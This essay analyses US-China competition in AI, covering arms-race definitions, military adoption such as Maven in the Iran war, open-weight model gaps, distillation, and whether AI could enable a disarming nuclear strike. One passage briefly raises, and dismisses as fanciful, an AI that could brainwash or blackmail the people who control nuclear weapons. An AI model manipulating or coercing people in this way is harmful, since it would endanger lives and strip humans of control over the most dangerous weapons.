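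Scharre's verdict therefore still holds under Wallace's definition, but it is less secure than it was in 2021, when he could say that AI spending was trivial. As of December 2026, the better argument is that Congress has not provided most of the money the Pentagon wants for AI and drones, and that no public evidence shows China's military spending growing at an arms-race pace. A new US funding bill would change the first point, but the definition would be fully met only if China's spending surged similarly.

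People who use a looser definition can reasonably reach the opposite conclusion. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) write that "arms race dynamics are already observable". They point out that smaller wars serve as testing grounds for military AI, and that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already share what they learn. This is good evidence that countries respond to each other's weapons, which is half of what "arms race" means, but it does little to show whether they are building up unusually fast.

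### An "adoption competition"

In his October 2025 interview with Rodriguez, Scharre again rejected the idea of a spending race and said AI made up roughly 1% of the American defense budget. Rodriguez summarizes Scharre's alternative as an "adoption competition", in which the important question is which militaries can learn to use AI well.

He argues that in most revolutions in military tactics, having the technology first, or even having the best version, mattered less than working out how to use it. Some armies learned to use tanks and aircraft much better than others did. If this is true of AI, a budget is a poor measure of who is ahead, because a country gains very little from systems its soldiers never learn to use.

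It also makes the balance of power harder to judge. A government can count its rival's ships and planes and may decide against a war it would probably lose. Scharre doubts that anyone could compare two armies' algorithms for controlling drone swarms without fighting. Each side might then believe it would win.

### A competition in speed

Scharre replaces the arms race framing with Jervis's security dilemma. He thinks making a rival less secure can be useful because it may deter an attack, but the rival's response can cause harm. In the First World War, for example, German fears about French work on poison gas encouraged Germany to develop and use its own chemical weapons. Once both sides used gas, their soldiers suffered more and neither side gained much military advantage.

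Scharre worries that AI could do something similar by making war too fast for people to control. He thinks humans and machines together would make the best decisions, but a machine alone is quicker. In 2016, Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, asked what the United States should do if its rivals "go to Terminators" that make worse decisions, but faster. An army that kept people in charge of every decision might lose to such a force, so it would have a reason to automate too. Once both sides had automated, they would have less control over the fighting, with neither ahead.

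Some machines already work at this speed. Since at least the 1980s, warships have had air defenses with an automatic mode that can shoot down incoming missiles without a person approving each shot. Crews rarely use that mode in combat. A similar land-based system, Patriot, was involved in friendly-fire incidents in 2003. Scharre imagines this limited machine control spreading over several decades to a whole front, with thousands of drones on each side reacting to each other. Some Chinese scholars have called the point at which combat becomes too fast for humans to make the decisions a battlefield "singularity".

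His main evidence for the danger comes from stock markets. Trading programs that act within milliseconds have contributed to "flash crashes", in which prices suddenly plunge or leap. Regulators now halt trading automatically when prices move too fast. A "flash war" would have no regulator to stop it, and leaders who wanted to end it might be unable to give orders fast enough to keep up with their own forces.

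Although Scharre wants to retire the phrase "arms race", he calls this "an arms race in speed". He uses the term as biologists do, for predators and prey that keep evolving to outrun each other. Such a competition doesn't require unusual growth in spending, so Wallace's test would not detect it.

This argument relies heavily on analogy. An army has stronger reasons than a trading firm to keep control of its machines, since commanders want weapons they can trust and forces that obey them. Scharre acknowledges this and says senior American officers generally want a human to make the decisions. He expects success in battle to determine eventually whether humans keep that role, which would make the pressure to automate strongest in a long war between well-matched opponents.

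### Shortcuts on testing

Scharre's other concern is that armed forces will put AI into service before they test it properly. His best example is an aircraft, the V-22 Osprey, which takes off like a helicopter and then tilts its rotors forward to fly like a plane. Four crashed during development, killing 30 American service members. A rotor that descends too fast can sink into its own turbulent downwash and lose lift, a condition called a vortex ring state. The program had planned 103 tests of how the V-22 behaved in this condition but ran only 33 because of pressure to stay on schedule, according to a Government Accountability Office investigation that Scharre cites. In April 2000, a V-22 entered this condition and crashed, killing 19.

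The V-22 case shows that a military under pressure will skip tests even when lives depend on them, but not that foreign competition causes this. The program manager blamed a funding deadline, and Scharre mentions no rival power that was about to field a tiltrotor. If ordinary budget pressure was enough, armed forces may cut corners on AI whether or not anyone calls the competition a race, though a perceived race would give them another reason to hurry.

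Slow bureaucracies may help protect armed forces from this mistake, but a program can be slow overall and still rush the part that matters most for safety. Scharre gives the example of the F-35 fighter, which took 25 years to get from initial conception to first operational deployment. The Pentagon still started producing the jet before its first test flight, a decision that a senior official later called "acquisition malpractice".

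AI makes the problem harder because it can fail in ways that standard tests do not catch. A 2019 RAND study requested by Congress found the Pentagon's testing methods "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications", especially where safety was critical. Armed forces also tolerate considerable risk in peacetime. Accidents outside combat killed more than 5,000 American service members between 2006 and 2020, nearly a third of all deaths in the forces. A military used to such losses may not require a useful new weapon to be perfectly safe.

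### Whether arms races lead to war

The label matters because arms races may tend to end in war. If they do, calling something an arms race is a warning, and wrongly denying that it is one could be dangerous.

Wallace's own research is the best-known evidence for the warning. He examined 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 (82%) led to war, compared with three (4%) of the other 71. These results seemed to show that an arms race makes an ordinary crisis very dangerous.

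Other researchers soon found problems with the count. Wallace split each large war into pairs of opposing states, so many of his cases came from the two world wars and were not really independent. In 1983 Paul Diehl recounted with a different measure of military build-ups and got a much weaker result. Only a quarter of the disputes that followed a build-up on both sides led to war, and more than three-quarters of the wars happened without such a build-up.

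In a 2011 study, Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl examined whether states in arms races were long-standing rivals. Rivals are more likely both to arm against each other and to fight, so an arms race may partly be a symptom of the hostility that leads to war. They found that arms races raise the risk of war, but mainly between established rivals.

These findings weaken the claim that an arms race by itself leads two countries toward war. But the United States and China are established rivals, so a real arms race between them would still be worrying. They could also fight without one, as states did in most of the wars Diehl studied. The studies all measured total military spending, so they cannot show whether competition in AI adds to the danger.

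Glaser argues that some build-ups are the best choice a state has, so a state threatened by a rival would not necessarily be safer if it stopped arming. The dangers that concern Scharre most, faster wars and untested weapons, could arise even if military budgets grew at a normal rate.

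## Whether a lead in a general-purpose technology can be held

The case for racing assumes that a country that gets ahead in AI can stay ahead long enough to benefit. The political scientist Michael Horowitz gave an early reason to doubt this in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). He thought AI had more in common with electricity or the combustion engine, which he called "enabling" technologies, than with any specific weapon.

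The first country to develop a general-purpose technology such as electricity gains very little until thousands of businesses work out how to use it, and by then other countries have it too. By contrast, the first country with a new missile can threaten others with it immediately.

Horowitz was writing about narrow AI, meaning systems for limited tasks such as playing Go, so his comparison does not settle what would happen with AGI.

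### Ordinary engineers

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, turned the comparison into a theory in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He explained the theory in *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), an interview on the podcast The New Bazaar.

Ding thinks general-purpose technologies have the most potential to change which country is richest, because they make most industries more productive. Electric cars, by contrast, are important mainly for transport. AI will transform how companies make them, but better electric cars will do little for AI. No country can monopolize invention in a field as wide as AI or electricity, so the advantage goes to the country that puts the technology to use most widely. Scholars call this spread "diffusion".

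Diffusion is slow because users have to reorganize their work. Factories gained little from electricity at first because they only replaced the central steam engine with an electric one and kept the shafts and belts that carried its power to every machine. Productivity rose only when they gave each machine its own supply of electricity and rebuilt the factory around that. Changes like this need many people with a decent technical education. Ding therefore argues that ordinary engineers matter more than heroic inventors, and he puts most weight on the schools and universities that train engineers.

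Ding finds this pattern in three industrial revolutions. In the first, France produced many of the major breakthroughs, but Britain had more people who understood applied mechanics. In the second, from 1870 to 1913, America was not at the scientific frontier and sent its best chemistry students to Germany for their doctorates, but it came out ahead because it trained a wider base of mechanical engineers. In the third, Japan led the world in consumer electronics and raised its productivity from about 30% of the American level to within 5% of it. But America was better at getting computers into the rest of the economy, including services. Ding gives some of the credit to American universities, which could design their own software courses while Japan's education ministry tried to control the curriculum.

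Three cases are a small sample, and each has other possible explanations. Britain had cheap coal, for example, and the United States had a larger home market than Germany. In the Japanese case the leader kept its lead, which many theories would also predict. Still, the cases are good evidence against the assumption that the country with the best inventors wins.

These cases are weaker evidence that leads do not last, because Britain and the United States each stayed ahead for decades. If Ding is right, a country can hold a long lead in using a technology without ever having led in inventing it.

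Ding expects AI to take several decades to significantly affect the economy. This forecast is weakest on the role of engineers, because a country with too few of them may not be held back for long if AI systems can do much of the engineering. Ding accepts that adopting AI agents may depend more on communicating well than on engineering.

### Knowledge that leaks

Ding focuses mainly on how a technology spreads within a country, while the American law professors Arbel and Tokson focus more on how it spreads between rivals. In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), they argue that the race framing fails as a description for two reasons.

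A race has a finish line. The space race reached its finish line when astronauts planted a flag on the Moon, but countries will go on adding to their AI capabilities indefinitely, so whoever is ahead has a temporary advantage. To make it permanent, the leader would have to conquer its rival, wreck its ability to do AI research or threaten it into submission. Arbel and Tokson think politicians who have this in mind should say so openly, because most people mean something else by winning a race.

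The other reason is that a leader's advances help its followers. In 2017 Google published the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but o1 proved what researchers had long suspected, that extra thinking time improves a model's answers, so competitors knew where to put their effort. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach.

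The four-month figure slightly understates how long DeepSeek took to catch up with o1. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of open and closed models by the research firm SemiAnalysis, found that R1 was still well behind o1 when it came out. An updated version of R1 closed the gap in May 2025, eight and a half months after the first o1 model. The comparison also notes that every major AI company was publishing research on extra thinking time by mid-2024, so DeepSeek might have built a reasoning model before long even if OpenAI had kept o1 secret.

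Arbel and Tokson have good support for their claim that o1 helped its followers. Their stronger claim is that a leader who speeds up may narrow its lead over its rivals.

### The gap in 2026

Most estimates compare "closed" models, which people can use only through the developer, with "open-weight" models, which anyone can download. The best closed models are American and the best open-weight ones are Chinese, so the comparison is a fair guide to the gap between the two countries.

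The most recent study, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), estimates that open-weight models are about three months behind closed ones. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337 on an index that combines many tests. The leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A closed model had first reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier.

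The research group Epoch AI gets similar results with its own index. Its *Open-weight models* puts the average gap at around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The gap is larger in cybersecurity, at six to seven months in October 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the gap in its own cybersecurity tests was four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

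The choice of tests can make a follower look closer than it is. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivaled the best American models on key tests. But the pseudonymous scaling01 (2026) notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that none of the 35 tests Moonshot published was about cybersecurity. Developers can also train for public tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

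All these estimates measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, which may differ from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. In July 2026 scaling01 put Kimi K3 about five months behind, but projected that Chinese models would need 11 months to match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. They seem to have been quicker. scaling01 rated Mythos Preview about level with Claude Fable 5, and on Raschka's index Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5 in November, seven months after Mythos was announced. However, the two writers used different indexes, and neither was measuring hacking ability alone.

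The evidence supports Arbel and Tokson on how quickly rivals copy an advance. OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch's index for roughly a year after March 2023, but no later model has led for much more than three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Cloutier and colleagues think the time open models need to catch up halves with each new generation of AI. Three generations are few to establish a pattern, and the result depends on which models one picks. The latest catch-up took 4.8 months counting from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, or six months counting from OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

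Individual companies lose their leads quickly, but the United States has kept its lead over China. Epoch AI finds that US companies have built every frontier model since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. So far the gap has not closed, but it also has not compounded the way advocates of racing expect.

### How much distillation explains

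The dispute is partly about how Chinese companies keep up. One explanation is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If distillation is the main reason for Chinese companies' progress, American companies could widen the gap by guarding their models better.

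Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread from university experiments into ordinary industrial use. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* describes an early project in which researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual training examples for an Alibaba model. China's commerce ministry replies that many American companies have distilled Chinese models too, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

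Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho, examines whether companies with a tenth of their rivals' computing power can make up the difference. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Ho thinks poorer companies are unlikely to out-invent richer ones, since testing new ideas takes a lot of computing. Copying other people's ideas helps, but the richer companies can copy too. Distillation is the most promising method, because it may cut the computing a follower needs several times over. Ho guesses that it narrows a tenfold gap without closing it, though he calls the evidence patchy.

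Distillation also works better for some skills than others. A very small model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers scored 84% on a mathematics test, not far below R1's 97%. On a test of graduate-level science, the small model scored 34%, compared with 72% for R1.

Others think the emphasis on distillation is a mistake. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, says it neglects training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practice. The leading American companies pay enormous sums for new ones, and followers buy them later for much less. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, thinks Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model so far, owes something to distillation from Claude but much of its performance to its size.

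The next year should provide a better test. In October 2026 Anthropic described stronger defenses against distillation, and the US government has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in other Asian countries. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that the gap could grow to nine months. Lambert and Mowshowitz will look right if it doesn't, but if it does, it will be hard to tell which of the two measures was responsible. Raschka's December figure of three months is too early to count as evidence either way.

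### What both countries can gain

Leaks hurt a company trying to stay ahead, but they often benefit everyone else. Copying an idea doesn't use it up, so Google could still use the transformer after OpenAI did, and Google's users gained from the competition.

Trade spreads the gains further. If AI lets a Chinese factory make batteries more cheaply, American buyers pay less for them, and the factory's better-paid workers can afford more imports. Ding says that even the most advanced economies get most of their productivity advances from abroad, so a country that closes itself off loses access to most new ideas. American businesses already benefit from Chinese AI. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. The economic contest is positive-sum in that both countries can end up richer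 than if neither had developed AI.

In some parts of AI, one company's gain is still another's loss, most obviously in market share. A customer who switches to Kimi may stop paying for Claude. In August 2026, seven of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers, were Chinese open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. But share of use can differ from share of revenue. Closed models took 96% of the revenue on OpenRouter between May and September 2025.

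Arbel and Tokson doubt that anyone can hold a market like this for long, because users switch easily between models and gain little from using the same one as everyone else. They may be right about the long run, but even a lead of a few months can be worth a lot of money. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annual revenue since it released its coding agent in May 2025.

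Technical standards are partly zero-sum, because everyone benefits from a common standard but the country whose companies write it has an advantage. The White House's AI Action Plan argues that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the standards for the world. Advanced chips are closer to zero-sum as long as they are scarce, since a chip in a Chinese data center cannot also be in an American one.

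A government may also care less about how much its country gains than about whether its rival gains more. Power depends on relative strength, so countries still compete for it even when a technology's effect on wealth is positive-sum. Russia, for example, lost ground to Britain in the 19th century.

### Leads that have lasted

Arbel and Tokson acknowledge two strong counterexamples to the idea that knowledge always leaks and erases a lead in advanced technology: stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits on computer chips. The leaders in both have stayed ahead for decades.

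They argue that these leads depend on factories, huge investments and know-how that engineers pick up on the job and cannot easily write down. AI advances spread more easily, through published papers, access to the models and researchers who change jobs. A thief can also copy the file that contains an AI model, which is not possible with a lithography machine.

This explains well why algorithms leak, but AI also runs on chips, and the best chips come from those machines. Part of the American lead in AI therefore depends on one of the technologies that Arbel and Tokson treat as an exception. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's next AI chip, the Ascend 950DT, will do 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin will do 50 quadrillion.

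Arbel and Tokson reply that o1 moved the contest from computing power to algorithms, where Chinese companies could innovate. Ho disagrees and considers computing power the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier. He thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, given export controls and the difficulty of making more chips in China. He is much less sure what will happen after that. His view fits the record since 2023 better, because the gap has persisted through several rounds of copying. Arbel and Tokson come close to conceding the point when they say that a lasting American lead may depend on chips, data centers and electricity. If so, a country can hold a lead in AI for some time, but mainly as an industrial lead.

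### AI that improves AI

Advocates of racing also reply with the dominance doctrine's claim that a lead will compound once AI does most AI research. Arbel and Tokson answer that this would create a durable lead only if progress were exponential. They instead expect limits on hardware and electricity to bring diminishing returns, and think followers would catch up soon after their own AI began to improve itself.

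The table shows how much a lead depends on the type of growth. In each row, the follower is on the same path as the leader but started six months later. The units are arbitrary.

| How capability grows | After one year (leader, follower) | After two years (leader, follower) |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every six months | 4 and 2 | 16 and 8 |
| Rises by one each month | 12 and 6 | 24 and 18 |
| Slows down (square root of months) | 3.5 and 2.4 | 4.9 and 4.2 |

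The difference in capability grows from 2 to 8 in the first case, stays at 6 in the second and shrinks from about 1.0 to 0.7 in the third. Arbel and Tokson are therefore right that slowing progress would make a lead less valuable, although the follower would never catch up just by following the same path.

Their evidence for slowing progress is that returns to scale in AI are roughly "log-linear", which means that each equal improvement requires multiplying computing power by the same factor. Suppose that factor is ten. A country with ten times its rival's computing power is then one step ahead, and it will still be one step ahead when both have a thousand times more. Log-linear returns make a lead expensive to extend, but they do not shrink it if the ratio between the two countries' computing power stays the same.

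Ding is skeptical for a different reason. He thinks that even if AI speeds up research, people will still have to monitor the new systems and reorganize their work around them. This argument is reasonable for the wider economy, but it applies less to an AI company that uses its own models for research and has a strong incentive to reorganize quickly.

In April 2026 Ho thought the gains from AI-assisted research were perhaps noticeable but not yet large. He expected them to become large within a few years, and said this could widen the gap even if the difference in computing power stayed the same, because the leading companies can run more copies of better models. The general measures show no clear widening by December 2026. But they cover only public models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. A company whose AI was rapidly improving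 itself might well keep that AI private, partly to prevent distillation, in which case the public gap could stay at three months while the real gap grew.

### Competing to use AI

Countries can compete to use AI even if nobody can hold a lead in inventing it. Scharre sees an "adoption competition" between armed forces. There is an equivalent in the civilian economy, and Ding's theory gives governments a reason to take it seriously. Schools and universities change slowly, so a country that is better at spreading AI could stay better for a generation. According to NDTV, China's government is already encouraging companies to use distillation to make AI cheap enough for the country's factories.

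This reply is correct, but it undermines much of the usual advice on how to win. A government that wanted its economy to make the most of AI would train more people to use it and stay open to foreign ideas, including Chinese ones. Secrecy and trade barriers may protect a lead in building models, but they make diffusion harder at home as well as abroad. A country could also move ahead in this contest without making its rival worse off.

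That reassurance does not apply to armies. And if a country could disarm a rival with a few months' lead in the best models, it would hardly matter which of them made better use of AI over the following thirty years.

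## Whether AI can give one side a decisive military advantage

Many security scholars doubt that AI can give one side a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to impose its will on every rival government. AI could help an army win every battle of a campaign without giving it that ability. Against a nuclear power, a decisive advantage also requires a way to prevent nuclear retaliation. The scholars' reasons for doubt range from the poor quality of military data to the difficulty of finding submarines.

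### Data and judgment

*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay 2022) treats AI as a cheap way to make predictions, which means filling in missing information from available information, such as working out from a satellite image whether a truck carries a missile. A Georgia Tech summary of the paper divides a decision into four parts: data about the situation, prediction, judgment about what to do in light of one's goals, and action. When the price of prediction falls, the things people use with it become more valuable, just as cheap printers raise the demand for ink, so AI makes good data and clear judgment more valuable.

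Businesses often have plenty of relevant data and agree on their goals. An online shop can learn from millions of similar purchases, and its managers agree that they want to sell more. In war, the enemy hides and lies, and members of a government may disagree about what they are fighting for. Past wars are also a poor guide to new ones. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) gives the example of data from counterinsurgency in Iraq and Afghanistan, which is of little use for training a model for today's conflicts.

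Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to make the armed forces that adopt it more complex and to lead rivals to attack each other's data and judgment, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Artificial Intelligence Increases the Importance of Humans in War* (2022). A weaker side that cannot match an algorithm may still be able to fool it. During the Vietnam War, the United States ran a system called Igloo White, which fed intelligence into a central computer to direct air strikes on North Vietnamese supply lines. Vietnamese decoys often misled the system, as Lindsay recalls in an article republished by Georgia Tech (2026).

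This argument is strongest against the idea that the country with the best model automatically has the best army. It is weaker as a forecast, because AI models can now plan and reason as well as predict, which makes the line between prediction and judgment less clear than it was in 2022. Even a perfect AI planner could not settle a divided government's disagreements about its aims, but a country with clear aims and good sensors might gain a great deal from one.

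### How long armies take to adopt AI

The political scientist James Fearon points out that a brilliant idea for a drone swarm is useless until someone builds the factories to make the drones. Armed forces then have to make thousands of decisions about how to use them, and the people involved often want different things. An article from the National Defense University likewise identifies "structures, processes, and people" as the main obstacle to military AI.

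Maven, the Pentagon's main AI targeting system, shows how long this takes. It began in 2017 as a project to sort drone footage, and the Army has tested it in exercises since 2020. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* reports that 20 soldiers using it could handle as much targeting work as 2,000 people did in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Its largest test so far was the war with Iran that began on February 28, 2026. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what they could have managed before. Lindsay thinks this depended on decades of earlier work on gathering intelligence and coordinating strikes.

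But Maven is also evidence that later improvements can come quickly. The Pentagon added Anthropic's Claude to the system in late 2024, and less than a year and a half later commanders were using it in a major war. After Anthropic refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, the Pentagon barred the company and recruited OpenAI and others to replace it. Once an army has built its procedures around an AI model, it may be able to swap in a better one in months. Slow adoption is therefore a stronger objection when a supposedly decisive weapon needs new hardware, such as sensors that can track submarines across an ocean.

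Soldiers also have to learn when to trust the new model's output. The foreword to *Fighting with Data* (2026), a US military study, calls this the central challenge, a bigger one than the technology itself.

### Iran

Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into a single picture of the battlefield. Klare (2026) explains in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that it also suggests which unit should attack a target and with what weapon. After a strike, it can review the damage reports and draw up a new target list within minutes. According to the White House, American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in 38 days.

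Nobody outside the military can tell how much of this was due to AI. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) cautions that it is unclear exactly how the United States used Maven. But the campaign is the best evidence yet on whether an AI-assisted air force can destroy an enemy's mobile missiles, which a disarming nuclear strike would have to do.

American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said on March 19 that missile attacks on American forces had fallen by 90%, according to KQ2. But most of the missile force survived. In May a US official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Iran still had about 75% of its prewar mobile launchers and 70% of its missiles. President Trump disputed this, saying Iran had 18 or 19% of its missiles left. Oman Observer's *Iran retains substantial missile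 capabilities* (2026) reports that classified American assessments were closer to the official's account. According to those assessments, Iran had regained the use of 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz.

Iran had spent decades digging tunnels for its launchers. Politis' *Despite Heavy Strikes, Iran Retains Significant Military Capability* reports an earlier American estimate that about half of the launchers were still intact. That half may have included some that bombs had buried but not destroyed. The figure in May was higher, perhaps because Iran had since dug out some launchers, though the two estimates may also have used different counting methods. i24NEWS's *Iran retains significant missile capability despite weeks of US-led strikes* describes Iran's use of decoys and its quick repairs to damaged launchers.

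Cutting the enemy's missile fire by 90% is a major success in a conventional war, but against a nuclear power the remaining 10% could destroy several cities. The United States also had weeks to hunt Iran's launchers, whereas a disarming strike would have to succeed before the other side could fire. The comparison is limited because a nuclear attacker could use far more powerful weapons against tunnels, and the AI of early 2026 was not superintelligence.

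The war also provided a deadly example of bad data. On the first day, an American missile hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. According to a preliminary military assessment, American intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had become a school. Klare says it is unclear whether AI played any part, and officials told *The New York Times* that human error was the likelier cause. Either way, faster targeting does not correct an outdated map, and it leaves people less time to notice the error.

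### Drones in Ukraine and Nagorno-Karabakh

Drones have changed the war in Ukraine but have not decided it. Paul Scharre told Rodriguez that drones seem to have made the front lines more static, because neither side can gather troops for an assault without the other seeing them. Ukraine's cheap drone boats largely neutralized Russia's Black Sea fleet, but the land war continued.

Fearon credits Azerbaijan's early use of drones with part of its conquest of Nagorno-Karabakh, a territory it had disputed with Armenia for decades. He accepts that AI could similarly help other countries take territory from non-nuclear opponents, or land that a nuclear power does not consider vital. He worries about Taiwan in particular, since better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack. He guesses that AI will favor defenders once more than one country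 has it, because attackers have to cross open ground.

### Why nuclear weapons raise the bar

Fearon's main argument in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is about nuclear powers. He means it to apply to everything from today's models to superintelligence.

He starts from a point the economist Thomas Schelling made in the 1960s. Nuclear weapons changed international politics because a country can use them to destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy. Before 1945, a country like that would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. North Korea's nuclear weapons now make invading it extremely dangerous, even though America has thousands more. American superiority has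 not persuaded the Kim family to give up its weapons either.

Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to wrestling, in which the stronger side could throw the weaker one whether or not it cared more about the outcome. He compares a serious crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A country that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so how much each side cares about the outcome matters at least as much as how strong it is.

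If this is right, even an enormous economic boom from AI would not let a country conquer or fully control a nuclear-armed rival. To do that, the country would need to destroy the rival's nuclear forces before they could be used, or build a nearly perfect defense against them. Fearon thinks both are very unlikely.

### What a disarming strike would have to achieve

An attacker would have to deal with every part of the rival's nuclear force at about the same time. The table lists the main tasks and some of the countermeasures Fearon describes.

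| Target | What the attacker must do | How the rival could respond |
|---|---|---|
| Submarines | Find and destroy all of them at once | Move some into large inland lakes, such as Lake Baikal |
| Mobile launchers | Track each one and hit it before it moves or fires | Use decoys and unpredictable routes |
| Bombers | Destroy them before they can attack | Hide them or keep some in the air |
| Hidden or buried weapons | Find stores whose locations are secret | Add more hiding places and decoys |
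| Command systems | Disable them until the other attacks are over | Keep them off outside networks and add backup channels |

Destroying all of a rival's launchers is difficult even when the chance of destroying each one is very high. Suppose the rival has 100 launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 100 is only about 37%. Even at 99.9% per launcher, there would be about a one in ten chance that at least one survived.

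A real attacker would not know these probabilities. It could test its sensors and missiles separately, but it could never test thousands of people and machines working together against a real enemy's nuclear force. Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could reliably estimate the chance of success. In a 2023 book that Fearon cites, Edward Geist argues that combining all the sensor data may be impossible for any computer, and decoys make the problem even harder.

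Some countermeasures work no matter how intelligent the attacker is. If a general chooses between two plans by tossing a coin in private, an AI cannot predict the choice, because it cannot observe the toss. A commander could choose the routes of mobile launchers in the same way.

The calculation assumes that each launcher survives or fails independently. A cyberattack might disable them all at once by exploiting a shared flaw, which makes it a more serious threat than better sensors or missiles. Fearon replies that the launchers would probably be disabled only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to bomb the weapons or overthrow the government before the rival recovered. He also wants countries to "air-gap" their command systems more strictly, keeping them physically separate from outside networks. Air gaps can still be breached, as when the Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian centrifuges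 that had no connection to the internet.

### Getting past a perfect shield

A missile shield would have to work almost perfectly, and Fearon thinks building one would be even harder than carrying out a disarming strike. A rival could overwhelm the shield with decoys and with missiles that change course unpredictably. It might also smuggle in small nuclear bombs, just as traffickers get huge quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to keep them out. Ukraine has already smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields.

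Some historical evidence supports Fearon's expectation that countries would respond. Russia's worries about American missile defense appear to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo that a missile shield could not stop.

Countermeasures such as hiding nuclear bombs in cities, or building missiles that cannot receive new orders after launch, might preserve deterrence and still make the world much more dangerous. Fearon acknowledges that the steps countries take to restore deterrence could bring new dangers as well as high costs.

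His argument also assumes that the rival has time to adapt. It could build decoys quickly, but not submarines. If AI compressed decades of military research into a year or two, as Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts, a country with a small arsenal might not adapt fast enough. A country with many kinds of nuclear weapons would have a larger margin for error. China is somewhere in between, with about 600 warheads to America's 3,700, according to AI Frontiers.

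Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control nuclear weapons. He considers this fanciful, and adds that a world with such an AI would have bigger problems than nuclear strategy. He worries less that AI will let one great power defeat another than that it will help terrorists make biological weapons or propagandists destroy people's trust in each other.

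### The jump in hacking ability

The strongest evidence against the skeptics comes from computer security. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access because of its hacking ability. Two months later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

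Most of these tests measure whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The evidence on whether models can find new flaws is less clear. At 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws that came to light was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered partner organizations up to $100 million in credits to search their software, so more searching probably explains some of the increase. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

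The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. In one of the institute's simulated networks, Mythos completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts. No other model had completed it.

These results are evidence against the view that AI will improve smoothly enough for defenders always to anticipate new capabilities. They also fit Fearon's biggest concession, that a country could gain a great deal in a conventional war if it alone could disable its enemy's military networks and keep its own secure. But none of the tests involved a nuclear command system, and a model that can break into a web browser may be no help against a submarine that is not connected to a network.

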